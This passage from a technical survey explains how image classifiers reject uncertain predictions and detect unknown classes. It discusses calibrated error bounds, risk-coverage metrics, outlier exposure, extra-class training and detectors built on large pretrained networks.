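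With labelled images, the designer can also limit the error rate among accepted predictions. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) did this for a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92.92 percent accuracy. For each candidate threshold, it counted the errors among the accepted calibration images and calculated an upper confidence bound on the true error rate. It then chose the threshold that accepted the most images while keeping the bound under 5 percent. Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one looks good by luck, so it made the bounds more conservative, so that they held for all 315 combinations of score, threshold and calibration size at once, with 95 percent confidence.

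With 1,000 calibration images and entropy as the score, the chosen threshold accepted 84.82 percent of the test images, and 2.05 percent of the accepted labels were wrong. This error rate was well below the 5 percent limit because the bound allows for an unlucky calibration sample. A threshold has to accept at least 171 calibration images to meet the limit, even if it lets through no errors. With only 250 calibration images, no threshold met the limit for the distance-based score or for a combination of all three signals.

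The guarantee assumes that future images come from the same population as the calibration images, as Gogulapati acknowledges. His entropy threshold accepts about 8,480 of 10,000 known-class images and mislabels 174 of them. Accepting about 260 unknown-class images as well would break the guarantee by pushing the error rate above 5 percent. If the threshold accepted 40 percent of unknown-class images, for example, the error rate would pass 5 percent once such images made up about 6 percent of all incoming images.

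Jaeger and colleagues tested a similar guarantee on CIFAR-100, with a maximum error rate of 15 percent. It held on new images of the same kind but started to fail when they corrupted the images. They also found that rounding can leave a designer with no useful threshold. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, a softmax output very close to 1 rounds to exactly 1, and no threshold can separate tied scores. This rounding affected 82 percent of a vision transformer's scores on CIFAR-10. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the AUC for detecting mistakes from 0.859 to 0.949.

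### Risk and coverage

Researchers in selective classification, the study of classifiers that may decline to answer, describe a threshold by two numbers. Coverage is the share of predictions the system accepts. Selective risk is the share of accepted predictions that are wrong, or one minus precision. At the threshold Chen and colleagues chose, the meta-model has coverage of about 38 percent and selective risk of 29 percent on the mixed pool.

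Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. In the earlier example of ten predictions, the risk is 0 after accepting the first prediction, 1/2 after the second, 1/3 after the third, and so on, ending at 6/10 after all ten. The average of these ten risks is about 0.41.

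Jaeger and colleagues recommended the AURC as the main measure for any method meant to catch a classifier's failures, whatever their cause, partly because the AUC doesn't depend on how many failures there are. A method that changes how the classifier is trained can cause extra mistakes and still get a better AUC if those mistakes are easy to spot. The AURC also reflects the extra mistakes. For example, the learned score ConfidNet ranked mistakes better than a rival that averages many runs of the network with random units switched off. But the averaging also made the classifier more accurate, which gave the rival a lower, and therefore better, AURC on both CIFAR-10 (0.0052 against 0.0053) and CIFAR-100 (0.067 against 0.073).

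They compared methods on ordinary test images, corrupted images, unfamiliar varieties of known classes, and new classes. No published method they tested beat the softmax baseline across all four. However, their tests on new classes leave out the classifier's mistakes on known classes, to keep the focus on the new ones. Those results therefore don't describe a pool like the one Chen and colleagues used, where the same threshold applies to both kinds of error.

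#### Corrections to the AURC

Some of the same researchers later showed that the AURC gives too much weight to a few confident errors (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024, *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*). The AURC can even improve when both the accuracy and the AUC get worse.

Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024) give a formula for the weights in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*. If a fraction G of all predictions score below a given error, that error has a weight of −ln(1 − G). An error in the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.69, while one that outranks 99 percent of predictions has a weight of 4.6. The researchers also caution that an AURC calculated from a finite test set is generally biased, though the bias disappears as the set grows.

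Traub and colleagues propose dividing the number of accepted errors by all predictions instead of by the accepted ones. The area under the resulting curve is the AUGRC, the measure that Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used. An error's weight is then simply G, so one near the top counts about twice as much as one in the middle. The new measure depends only on the AUC and the share of predictions that are correct, a:

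AUGRC = (1 − AUC) × a × (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)².

In a CIFAR-10 test, one method scored better on the AURC than another that had both a more accurate classifier and a better ranking. Four confident errors explained most of the difference. Both methods made their most confident errors on ambiguous or wrongly labelled images, so the AURC had in effect penalized a method for predictions that differed from bad labels. Switching to the AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of six datasets.

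The AUGRC still depends heavily on the mix of images. On the noisy-label pool, where only 38.7 percent of predictions are correct, the formula gives 0.226 for the meta-model and 0.254 for the MSP, and even a perfect ranking would score 0.188. With 1,000 unknown-class images, the same meta-model's value falls to about 0.07.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested whether the AUGRC and a single threshold rank the same scores highest, using 48 combinations of classifier, dataset and type of test. In 83 percent of them, the score with the best AUGRC was also in the leading group at the threshold that accepts 95 percent of positives. This agreement is reassuring, but it arises partly because the single threshold separated the scores less clearly, so its leading groups averaged 4.1 members instead of 2.5.

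None of these areas reflects how serious each error is. *UtilityBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models, proves that two systems can have identical risk at every level of coverage, and so the same AURC, but differ in usefulness because one makes more serious errors. The same would be true of two image classifiers if one mistook a pickup for a truck and the other mistook a pedestrian for a road sign.

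### Combining evidence about mistakes and unknowns

A system that has to catch both mistakes and unknown classes can use a separate score for each. To see what the ideal rule looks like, suppose that rejecting a known-class image costs 1, accepting any wrong label costs c, and rejecting an unknown-class image costs nothing. Let r be the chance that the label is wrong if the image belongs to a known class, and let g be how probable the image is among unknown images divided by how probable it is among known ones. If π is the share of unknown images, the system should accept the label when

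c × r + c × π / (1 − π) × g < 1.

The boundary between accepting and rejecting is a straight line when r is plotted against g. *SCOD* (2024) proves that the best rule has this general form. The MSP gives information only about r, so it isn't enough in general. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) shows that decisions based on the MSP can be arbitrarily bad, because an image may have an MSP near 1 and still be far more typical of the unknown classes than of the known ones.

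The formula also shows that the decision depends on the share of images that are unknown. Suppose c is 3 and an image has an r of 0.1 and a g of 0.5. If half of all images are unknown, the left side is 1.8 and the system should reject the label. If one image in eleven is unknown, the left side is 0.45 and the system should accept the label.

*SCOD* also proves that no method can reliably learn the best rule from known-class images alone without further assumptions, and proposes learning it with the help of an unlabelled mixture of known and unknown images. Most methods use an ordinary detection score in place of g. SIRC, for instance, combines such a score with a softmax-based one into a single number. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022), which introduced SIRC, reports that better detection of unknown classes often worsens performance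 on the combined task. It also reports that how methods compare depends on the share of unknown images, the relative weight given to the two errors, and which unknown images appear.

### Two scores with a threshold for each

Li and colleagues' system checks the two scores separately, accepting a label only if one passes a threshold for unknown classes and the other passes a threshold for mistakes. This is simpler than the ideal rule, but it can lead to a different decision in borderline cases. In the example with equal numbers of known and unknown images, an r of 0.3 and a g of 0.3 would each pass a limit of 1/3, but together they give 1.8, so the label should be rejected.

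They evaluate each rule by its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, at the best pair of thresholds. Recall here is the share of all known-class images that the system accepts and labels correctly, so it can't exceed the classifier's accuracy. They also calculate an AURC from the lowest risk that any pair of thresholds achieves at each level of coverage, counting coverage over known-class images only. The table shows some results for a CIFAR-100 classifier.

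| Rule | F1, near | F1, far | AURC, near | AURC, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP alone | 67.42 | 57.03 | 0.203 | 0.368 |
| Nearest neighbour alone | 67.10 | 57.47 | 0.221 | 0.347 |
| GRAM alone | 53.23 | 46.09 | 0.536 | 0.549 |
| MSP and nearest neighbour | 67.67 | 58.26 | 0.197 | 0.335 |
| MSP and GRAM | 67.42 | 59.16 | 0.201 | 0.313 |

Adding the best second score to the MSP raised F1 by 2.13 points on far unknowns but only 0.25 on near ones. GRAM is a poor indicator of whether a label is right, and it is the worst of these scores by itself. But it was the best one to add on far unknowns, where the MSP could detect the classifier's mistakes.

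No other single score had a higher F1 than the MSP on near unknowns, either for this classifier or for an ImageNet one. On ImageNet, using the Mahalanobis score alongside the MSP lowered the AURC from 0.241 to 0.226 on near unknowns and from 0.098 to 0.077 on far ones. None of these tests used a ten-class classifier, so the scores may rank differently for one.

F1 scores in the near and far columns are not comparable, because F1 depends on precision, which depends on how many unknown images each test contains. The MSP's known-versus-unknown AUC was similar for both groups, at 0.808 and 0.793, but its F1 differed by more than 10 points.

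#### How much of the gain is real

Li and colleagues choose the best thresholds on the test images, which no user could do. Under this procedure, a pair of thresholds can never do worse than one, because the second can be set low enough to accept everything. A small gain is therefore weak evidence that the second score adds information. Even pairing the MSP with itself lowered the near AURC from 0.2026 to 0.2024. A useful control would be to pair the MSP with random numbers and measure the improvement.

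One of their comparisons also conflicts with the method as they define it. They report an F1 of 67.46 on near unknowns when they use VIM, a score that combines features and logits, to detect unknown classes and the MSP to detect mistakes. When they swap the two scores, F1 falls to 47.25. But the system accepts an image only if both scores pass, so swapping them can't change which images it could accept. The difference must come from the implementation, perhaps from which thresholds the search covered, so it doesn't show that VIM is a poor score for detecting mistakes.

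On near unknowns, better training produced larger gains than adding a second score did. SURE+, the researchers' own training method, raised the classifier's accuracy from 77.32 to 81.66 percent. With the MSP alone, F1 rose from 67.42 to 70.67 on near unknowns and from 57.03 to 61.35 on far ones. Some of that improvement comes directly from the higher accuracy, which leaves fewer mistakes to catch and raises the highest possible recall.

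### Thresholds that meet new unknowns

The researchers also ran a more realistic test. They chose thresholds for a CIFAR-100 classifier using CIFAR-10 images as the unknowns, then applied those thresholds to a different set of unknowns, handwritten digits. The second score was ReAct, the capped energy score described earlier.

| Rule | F1 where thresholds were chosen | F1 on digits, same thresholds | F1 on digits, best thresholds |
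|---|---|---|---|
| MSP alone | 31.5 | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct alone | 31.7 | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 33.2 | 26.0 | 31.9 |

The pair still did better than either score alone after the move, so its advantage did not come only from choosing thresholds on the test images. But it led ReAct by just 1.1 points, and using the wrong thresholds lowered its result by 5.9 points, so ReAct alone with the right threshold would have done better than the pair with the old ones.

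The MSP's threshold changed the most, from 0.927 in the pair chosen on CIFAR-10 images to a best value of 0.371 for digits. ReAct could apparently reject most digits with little help from the MSP, and a strict MSP threshold mainly discarded correct labels. A designer could not have known this without seeing digits. Li and colleagues suggest generating artificial images to represent possible unknowns when choosing thresholds, but they have not tested the idea.

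The problem can be worse when the detector itself, and not only its threshold, has been fitted to particular unknown images. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) fitted linear detectors to a network's features and tested them both on the kinds of unknown images used for fitting and on kinds left out. At a threshold that accepts 95 percent of known images, one detector missed 4.98 percent of the unknowns on an ImageNet benchmark when their kind had been used for fitting and 35.32 percent when it had been left out. On a CIFAR-100 benchmark, the share it missed rose from 26.20 to 79.84 percent.

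## Detectors that have seen images from outside the ten classes

Most of the scores and meta-models described so far were built using only images from the known classes. A designer who can also collect images of other things can use them to train the classifier, either as examples that should get no confident label or as an eleventh class, or to fit a separate detector. Another option is to start from a network pretrained on a huge image collection, which probably includes many of the supposedly unknown classes. Each of these methods can raise the AUC, but often by replacing the original problem with an easier one.

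### Training the classifier to be unsure

Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed in 2018, keeps the ten outputs but changes the training. The network sees labelled images from the known classes along with unlabelled images from outside them, and minimizes

average over known images of −log p_y + α × average over outside images of −(log p_1 + … + log p_10) / 10.

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy, where y is the correct class. The second term has its minimum, log 10 or about 2.30, when all ten outputs equal 0.1. For the invented raccoon, with 0.853 for "dog", the second term is 5.36. The gradient of this term with respect to logit k is p_k − 0.1, so a training step on the raccoon sharply lowers the logit for "dog", slightly lowers the one for "cat" and raises the other eight. Training with both terms therefore favors features that distinguish raccoons from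 dogs.

An ideal network trained this way would have an MSP with a useful meaning. Let m be the chance that the label is right if the image belongs to a known class, and let g again be how probable the image is among outside images divided by how probable it is among known ones. Minimizing the loss exactly gives

MSP = (m + αg/10) / (1 + αg).

With α = 0.5 and m = 1, the MSP is 1 when g is 0, 0.70 when g is 1 and 0.25 when g is 10. In a pool where a third of the images are unknown, this MSP equals the chance that the label is right plus a tenth of the chance that the image is unknown. That is very close to the best possible score for the test that Chen and colleagues used. But g describes the outside images used in training, so the formula is not guaranteed to hold for other unknown images.

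### Which unknowns the exposure helps with

For the CIFAR-10 test in OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues took the outside images from ImageNet. They started with the 800 categories that are not in Tiny ImageNet and removed 203 related to CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which left 597. The table compares the results with those from two kinds of training that use no outside images. It also includes AOE, a variant of outlier exposure that Wan, Jiang and colleagues tested on the same benchmark in *AOE* (2026). The AUCs are for separating known from unknown classes, and all values are percentages.

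| Training | Near unknowns | Far unknowns | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with MSP | 88.03 | 90.73 | 95.06 |
| LogitNorm | 92.33 | 96.74 | 94.30 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.82 | 96.00 | 94.63 |
| AOE | 95.64 | 97.04 | 94.79 |

Outlier exposure raised the AUC on near unknowns by almost seven points compared with the MSP after ordinary training, a far larger gain than any post-hoc score gave. On far unknowns, LogitNorm did slightly better than outlier exposure, although it uses no outside images in training.

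The near average combines two test sets with very different results. The next table breaks down the averages and adds the nearest-neighbour score, the best of the main post-hoc scores on this benchmark. Some of the nearest-neighbour values are calculated from published averages.

| Unknown images | Nearest neighbour | Outlier exposure | AOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 89.73 | 90.54 | 91.68 |
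| Tiny ImageNet | 91.55 | 99.11 | 99.60 |
| Handwritten digits | 94.26 | 90.22 | 92.75 |
| House numbers | 92.67 | 99.60 | 99.84 |
| Textures and scenes, averaged | 92.46 | 97.08 | 97.79 |

On CIFAR-100 images, outlier exposure beat nearest neighbour by only 0.81 points. About nine tenths of its advantage on near unknowns came from Tiny ImageNet. The outlier training images and the Tiny ImageNet test images share no categories, but both sets come from ImageNet, while CIFAR-10 comes from a different collection. A network could learn to recognize ImageNet pictures by how they were collected and shrunk, and give them uniform outputs regardless of what they show.

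The results for a CIFAR-100 classifier are similar. With outlier exposure, its AUC was 99.89 on Tiny ImageNet but only 76.70 on CIFAR-10. VOS, a training method that uses no real outside images, reached 79.14 on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues conclude that outside images help mainly when the test unknowns resemble them, but their results don't show whether resemblance in subject or in source matters. An experiment could separate the two by taking the outside images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of both CIFAR datasets, after removing the known and test classes.

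Of two other variants, DOE transforms the outside images to make them harder for the current network, and DAL searches for the worst case within a certain distance of them. Both did better than AOE on CIFAR-100 images, with AUCs of 92.63 for DOE and 91.89 for DAL. On handwritten digits their AUCs fell to 85.16 and 75.35, well below nearest neighbour's. A designer comparing the methods' near averages would see almost no difference between DOE (94.84) and plain outlier exposure (94.82).

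### Softer targets

AOE changes what the network should output for an outside image. Wan and colleagues argue that a uniform target discards useful information, because a school bus really is more like a truck than like a cat. They replace the target with the network's own prediction, softened by a temperature T:

target = softmax(logits / T).

At a temperature of 2, the target for the raccoon would be 0.55 for "dog" and 0.20 for "cat". The gradient on the logit for "dog" is 0.853 − 0.551, or about 0.30, compared with 0.75 for a uniform target. The target flattens as the network's predictions do, so confidence still falls over many steps, but more gently. Training also adjusts T, with one term of the loss pushing the target to be flatter and another pulling it towards the current prediction. After training, the network runs as before, without T.

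The paper's theoretical case for this is weak. Its main theorem gives an upper limit on the gap between the average MSP of known and unknown images, but the limit includes a remainder term of unspecified size, so the theorem can't prove that uniform targets produce a smaller gap. The experiments are better evidence. Random soft targets, which contain no information about similarity, gave a near AUC of 95.01, compared with 94.82 for uniform targets and 95.64 for AOE. Preserving the similarities therefore seems to help a little, but random targets also produced about a quarter of AOE's gain over uniform targets, and the standard deviations between runs were 0.2 to 0.35 for uniform and random targets.

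### What exposure costs

Exposure lowered accuracy only slightly on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, from 95.06 to 94.63 percent, but much more on images of the ten classes that look different from those in CIFAR-10. Li, Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without exposure to the same 597 categories, three times each. They tested both versions on two other datasets with the same classes, STL-10 and CINIC-10, and on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow and fog. Exposure lowered accuracy on these images by more than ten percentage points.

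They explain the loss by the training goal, which is to make the network uncertain over a very wide range of inputs. When the ten outputs are almost equal, small differences decide the label. The choice of outside images may have made the problem worse. STL-10 and CINIC-10 both contain ImageNet photographs, so a network that had learned to give ImageNet pictures low confidence would also give low confidence to the dogs and trucks in these datasets. But this overlap can't explain losses on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

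In the same experiment, exposure improved detection on most of the unknown sets but not on handwritten digits. Li, Lu and colleagues suggest that digits differ too much from the natural photographs used for exposure. A system that may receive foggy pictures of known objects as well as pictures of unknown objects could easily lose more from exposure than it gains.

A classifier trained with outlier exposure still has ten labels and a confidence score, so it serves the same practical purpose as the original test. But its results no longer show what a classifier trained only on the ten classes can detect. They depend on which other pictures the designer collected, and a high AUC on pictures from the same source is little evidence that the classifier can detect other unknown classes, such as raccoons.

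### An eleventh class

The classifier can also be trained with the outside images as an eleventh class. It then no longer has to divide all the probability among the ten known classes, and the eleventh output can serve directly as a score for unknown images.

If an ideal network is trained on a mixture in which a share π of the images comes from outside, its eleventh output satisfies

p_11 / (1 − p_11) = π / (1 − π) × g.

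Ranking images by p_11 then gives the same order as ranking them by g, which is the best possible order for detecting these outside images. This fixes the problem that Li, Lu and colleagues object to, where a score measures doubt about the label instead of membership in the known classes. But they argue that the eleventh class works only if its training images represent the unknowns that will appear later.

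For their demonstration, they trained ResNet-18 on four CIFAR-100 classes, with keyboards and porcupines as the known classes and cups and skyscrapers in the extra class. They then tested it on the other 96 classes, using a language model to measure how close each class name was in meaning to the names used in training. The network detected bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. A network could separate the four training classes by treating anything furry as a porcupine, and training would not penalize it for including hamsters.

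This experiment shows how the method can fail, but it probably exaggerates how often it would, because it has only two known classes and two outside ones. Wan and colleagues report CIFAR-10 tests in which OCL, a method that adds an extra class, used the 597 ImageNet categories. Its AUC was 94.84 on near unknowns and 96.71 on far ones, about the same as outlier exposure or slightly better. Its accuracy on known classes was 93.83 percent, 1.23 points below ordinary training. A broad collection of outside images evidently helps, though the near average includes the same favourable Tiny ImageNet test.

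An extra class lets the classifier judge whether an image looks more like the ten classes or more like the chosen outside images. That may be what the user needs for a factory camera that photographs the same few kinds of foreign object every day. It is less suitable for a self-driving car, where Li, Lu and colleagues expect the unknowns to be different each time.

### A detector fitted on the wrong unknowns

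A designer can also leave the classifier unchanged and use examples of unknowns only to fit the detector. Capelli and colleagues included such a detector in their tests of MACS, the score based on class prototypes. This detector is the logistic regression on Mahalanobis distances described earlier, but with weights learned from both known and unknown images.

The detector was fitted once with scenes from Places365 and once with house numbers, and each version was tested on both. The table also shows a version that uses only the last layer before the logits and needs no examples of unknowns. Both classifiers were trained on CIFAR-100.

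| Detector | Transformer, scenes | Transformer, house numbers | VGG16, scenes | VGG16, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, no unknowns | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Several layers, fitted on scenes | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Several layers, fitted on house numbers | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.88 |

On the transformer, the detector fitted on scenes recognized scenes almost perfectly, while the one fitted on house numbers had an AUC of 0.03 on them, where chance is 0.5. The second detector separated scenes from known images very well but ranked them in the wrong order. In about 97 percent of random pairs of one scene and one known image, it scored the scene as more likely to be from the known classes.

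A regression can produce such a reversal when one layer's distance is low for one kind of unknown image and high for another. The distances below are invented to illustrate this.

| Images | Early-layer distance | Last-layer distance | Early minus last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| House numbers | 5 | 12 | −7 |
| Scenes | 15 | 12 | 3 |

House numbers are unusually plain, so in this example they lie closer to the average early-layer activations than known images do. A regression fitted on house numbers can learn that a small early-layer distance is a sign of an unknown image, and use the early-layer distance minus the last-layer distance as its confidence score. This score detects house numbers, but scenes have a large early-layer distance and so score higher than known images. The last-layer distance alone would have detected both house numbers and scenes.

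Reversing the sign of the real detector's score would raise its AUC on scenes from 0.03 to 0.97, but would lower its AUC on house numbers from 0.95 to 0.05. A designer who had only house numbers would have no reason to reverse the sign. The one-layer detector, which used no unknown images, would have been a much safer choice for this network.

With VGG16, the same mismatch did not worsen results on scenes and worsened them by only 0.06 on house numbers, and combining several layers worked far better than using one. Whether a fitted detector works on new kinds of unknown images therefore depends on the network as well as the images, and a good result on the kind used for fitting doesn't show whether the detector will work on others.

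Fitting the detector on more varied examples may help. Capelli and colleagues also used it to catch adversarial attacks, fitting it on three kinds of attack and testing it on a fourth. Its AUC on the fourth was at most 0.11 lower than when they fitted it on that attack. But all four attacks make small changes to pictures of known classes, so they have more in common than scenes and house numbers do.

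When the unknown images used for fitting and testing come from the same collection, this method departs further from the original question than any other in this section. The test then measures whether an ordinary two-class classifier can separate two collections after seeing labelled examples of both. Results with unknowns from different collections are closer to what a user would face.

### Large pretrained models

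In 2021, Fort and colleagues took a Vision Transformer pretrained to classify the roughly 21,000 categories of ImageNet-21K and trained it further on CIFAR-10. It reached an AUC of 0.985 against CIFAR-100, well above the roughly 0.9 that small networks trained only on CIFAR-10 still reach. The team considered the further training important for detecting near unknowns.

Newer networks seem to need less exposure to outside images. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) tested DINOv3, a family of networks that learn from images without labels, in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*. They left the networks unchanged and fitted two detectors to the features of known images, also without labels. They first shrank every picture to 32 by 32 pixels and then enlarged it, so that its original resolution could not reveal which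 dataset it came from.

The first detector is a Mahalanobis distance from a single overall mean. The second, ReSCOPED, examines the density of the features near each image. A small auxiliary network estimates the slope s of the logarithm of this density, and the detector computes

T = ‖s‖² / κ,

where κ measures how sharply the log-density curves downward. In a standard bell curve with many dimensions, T is close to 1 for typical points. Real features need not follow a bell curve, so the detector learns which values of T are common among known images and flags images with uncommon ones. The researchers chose its one noise setting on house numbers and celebrity faces, then used it for every test.

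With CIFAR-10 as the known set and CIFAR-100 as the unknown one, both detectors improved as the DINOv3 network grew. In the harder direction, with CIFAR-100 as the known set, ReSCOPED with the large network reached an AUC of 0.943 on CIFAR-10 images, while outlier exposure with ResNet-18 reached 0.767. The two systems differ in size, architecture and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate any one cause, but the gap is much larger than any that came from changing the score on a small network.

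Barkley and colleagues also found that the choice between the two detectors mattered less as the networks improved. This fits the earlier argument about features. If a network has already learned what distinguishes raccoons from dogs, even a simple distance measure can tell them apart.

These detectors receive no class labels, so their scores don't directly measure whether a classifier's label is right. On a pool like the one Chen and colleagues used, someone would still need the MSP or another score to catch the classifier's mistakes on known classes.

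#### Models that match images with words

CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and captions, can classify images without training on the ten classes. A designer supplies the ten class names, which are put into phrases such as "This is a dog". As *NegRefine* (2025) explains, one part of CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each phrase. The image gets the label whose phrase matches it best, and a score computed from the matches is used to accept or reject that label.

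If the score is the largest softmax output over the ten class names, there is still no output for "none of these". Adding names of things outside the ten classes, which researchers call negative labels, works much like adding an eleventh class without collecting pictures for it. A picture of a raccoon can then match "raccoon" better than "dog". The designer must still choose the names, and a name that also fits a known class could cause the system to reject images of that class.

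Zhang and colleagues compared CLIP, DINOv2 and an ordinary classifier on the thousand ImageNet classes, using networks of the same basic size. Without further training, CLIP was clearly better than the ordinary classifier on far unknowns, but the results on near unknowns were inconclusive. DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, was better on both after they trained a linear classifier on its features. They tested CLIP only with the MSP and the maximum logit, so a score designed for matching images with words might do better.

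Larger networks reduce the problem on ImageNet but don't remove it. Li, Lu and colleagues tested MSP thresholds that accept 95 percent of known images against ImageNet-OOD, a set of unknowns chosen to resemble the known classes. The threshold accepted 83 percent of the unknown images with ResNet-18 and 56 percent with the largest version of DINOv2. Even the oracle described earlier fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUC with DINOv2. That estimate is for ImageNet, so it isn't a limit for ten-class problems, where the results are already better.

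### Whether a class seen in pretraining is still unknown

ImageNet-21K contains categories for many of the animals and objects in CIFAR-100, so a network pretrained on it has learned to recognize some of the "unknown" classes before the test. DINOv3 and CLIP were not trained on such a list of categories, but their very large collections of web images almost certainly include CIFAR-100 classes such as raccoons.

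Li, Lu and colleagues found signs that this kind of overlap matters. They compared the accuracy of 54 ImageNet classifiers with the AUC of their MSP. Among classifiers of low or moderate accuracy, AUC rose almost linearly with accuracy. Above roughly 75 percent accuracy, the AUC on ImageNet-OOD depended more on the pretraining data. It jumped for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, with almost no change in accuracy. The images in ImageNet-OOD come from ImageNet-21K, so those networks had probably trained on the test classes, and perhaps on the test images.

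For a system whose only labels are the ten CIFAR-10 classes, a raccoon is an unknown-class image even if the network's pretraining data included raccoons. The test is therefore still fair if the user wants to know whether the system will set raccoons aside, and a pretrained network is a good choice. Pretraining differs from outlier exposure because it doesn't train the network to treat raccoons as outside the ten classes. It supplies features that can separate raccoons from the known classes, but the detector still has to distinguish them using only known-class images as a reference.

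The same result is weak evidence about classes absent from pretraining. A plankton survey may photograph organisms that hardly appear on the web, and a network's success with raccoons does not show that its features would separate those organisms from the known ones. Testing that would require unknown classes that were verifiably absent from the pretraining data, such as newly collected specimens. CIFAR-100's classes are very unlikely to qualify for a large network pretrained on web images, because they are everyday animals and objects.
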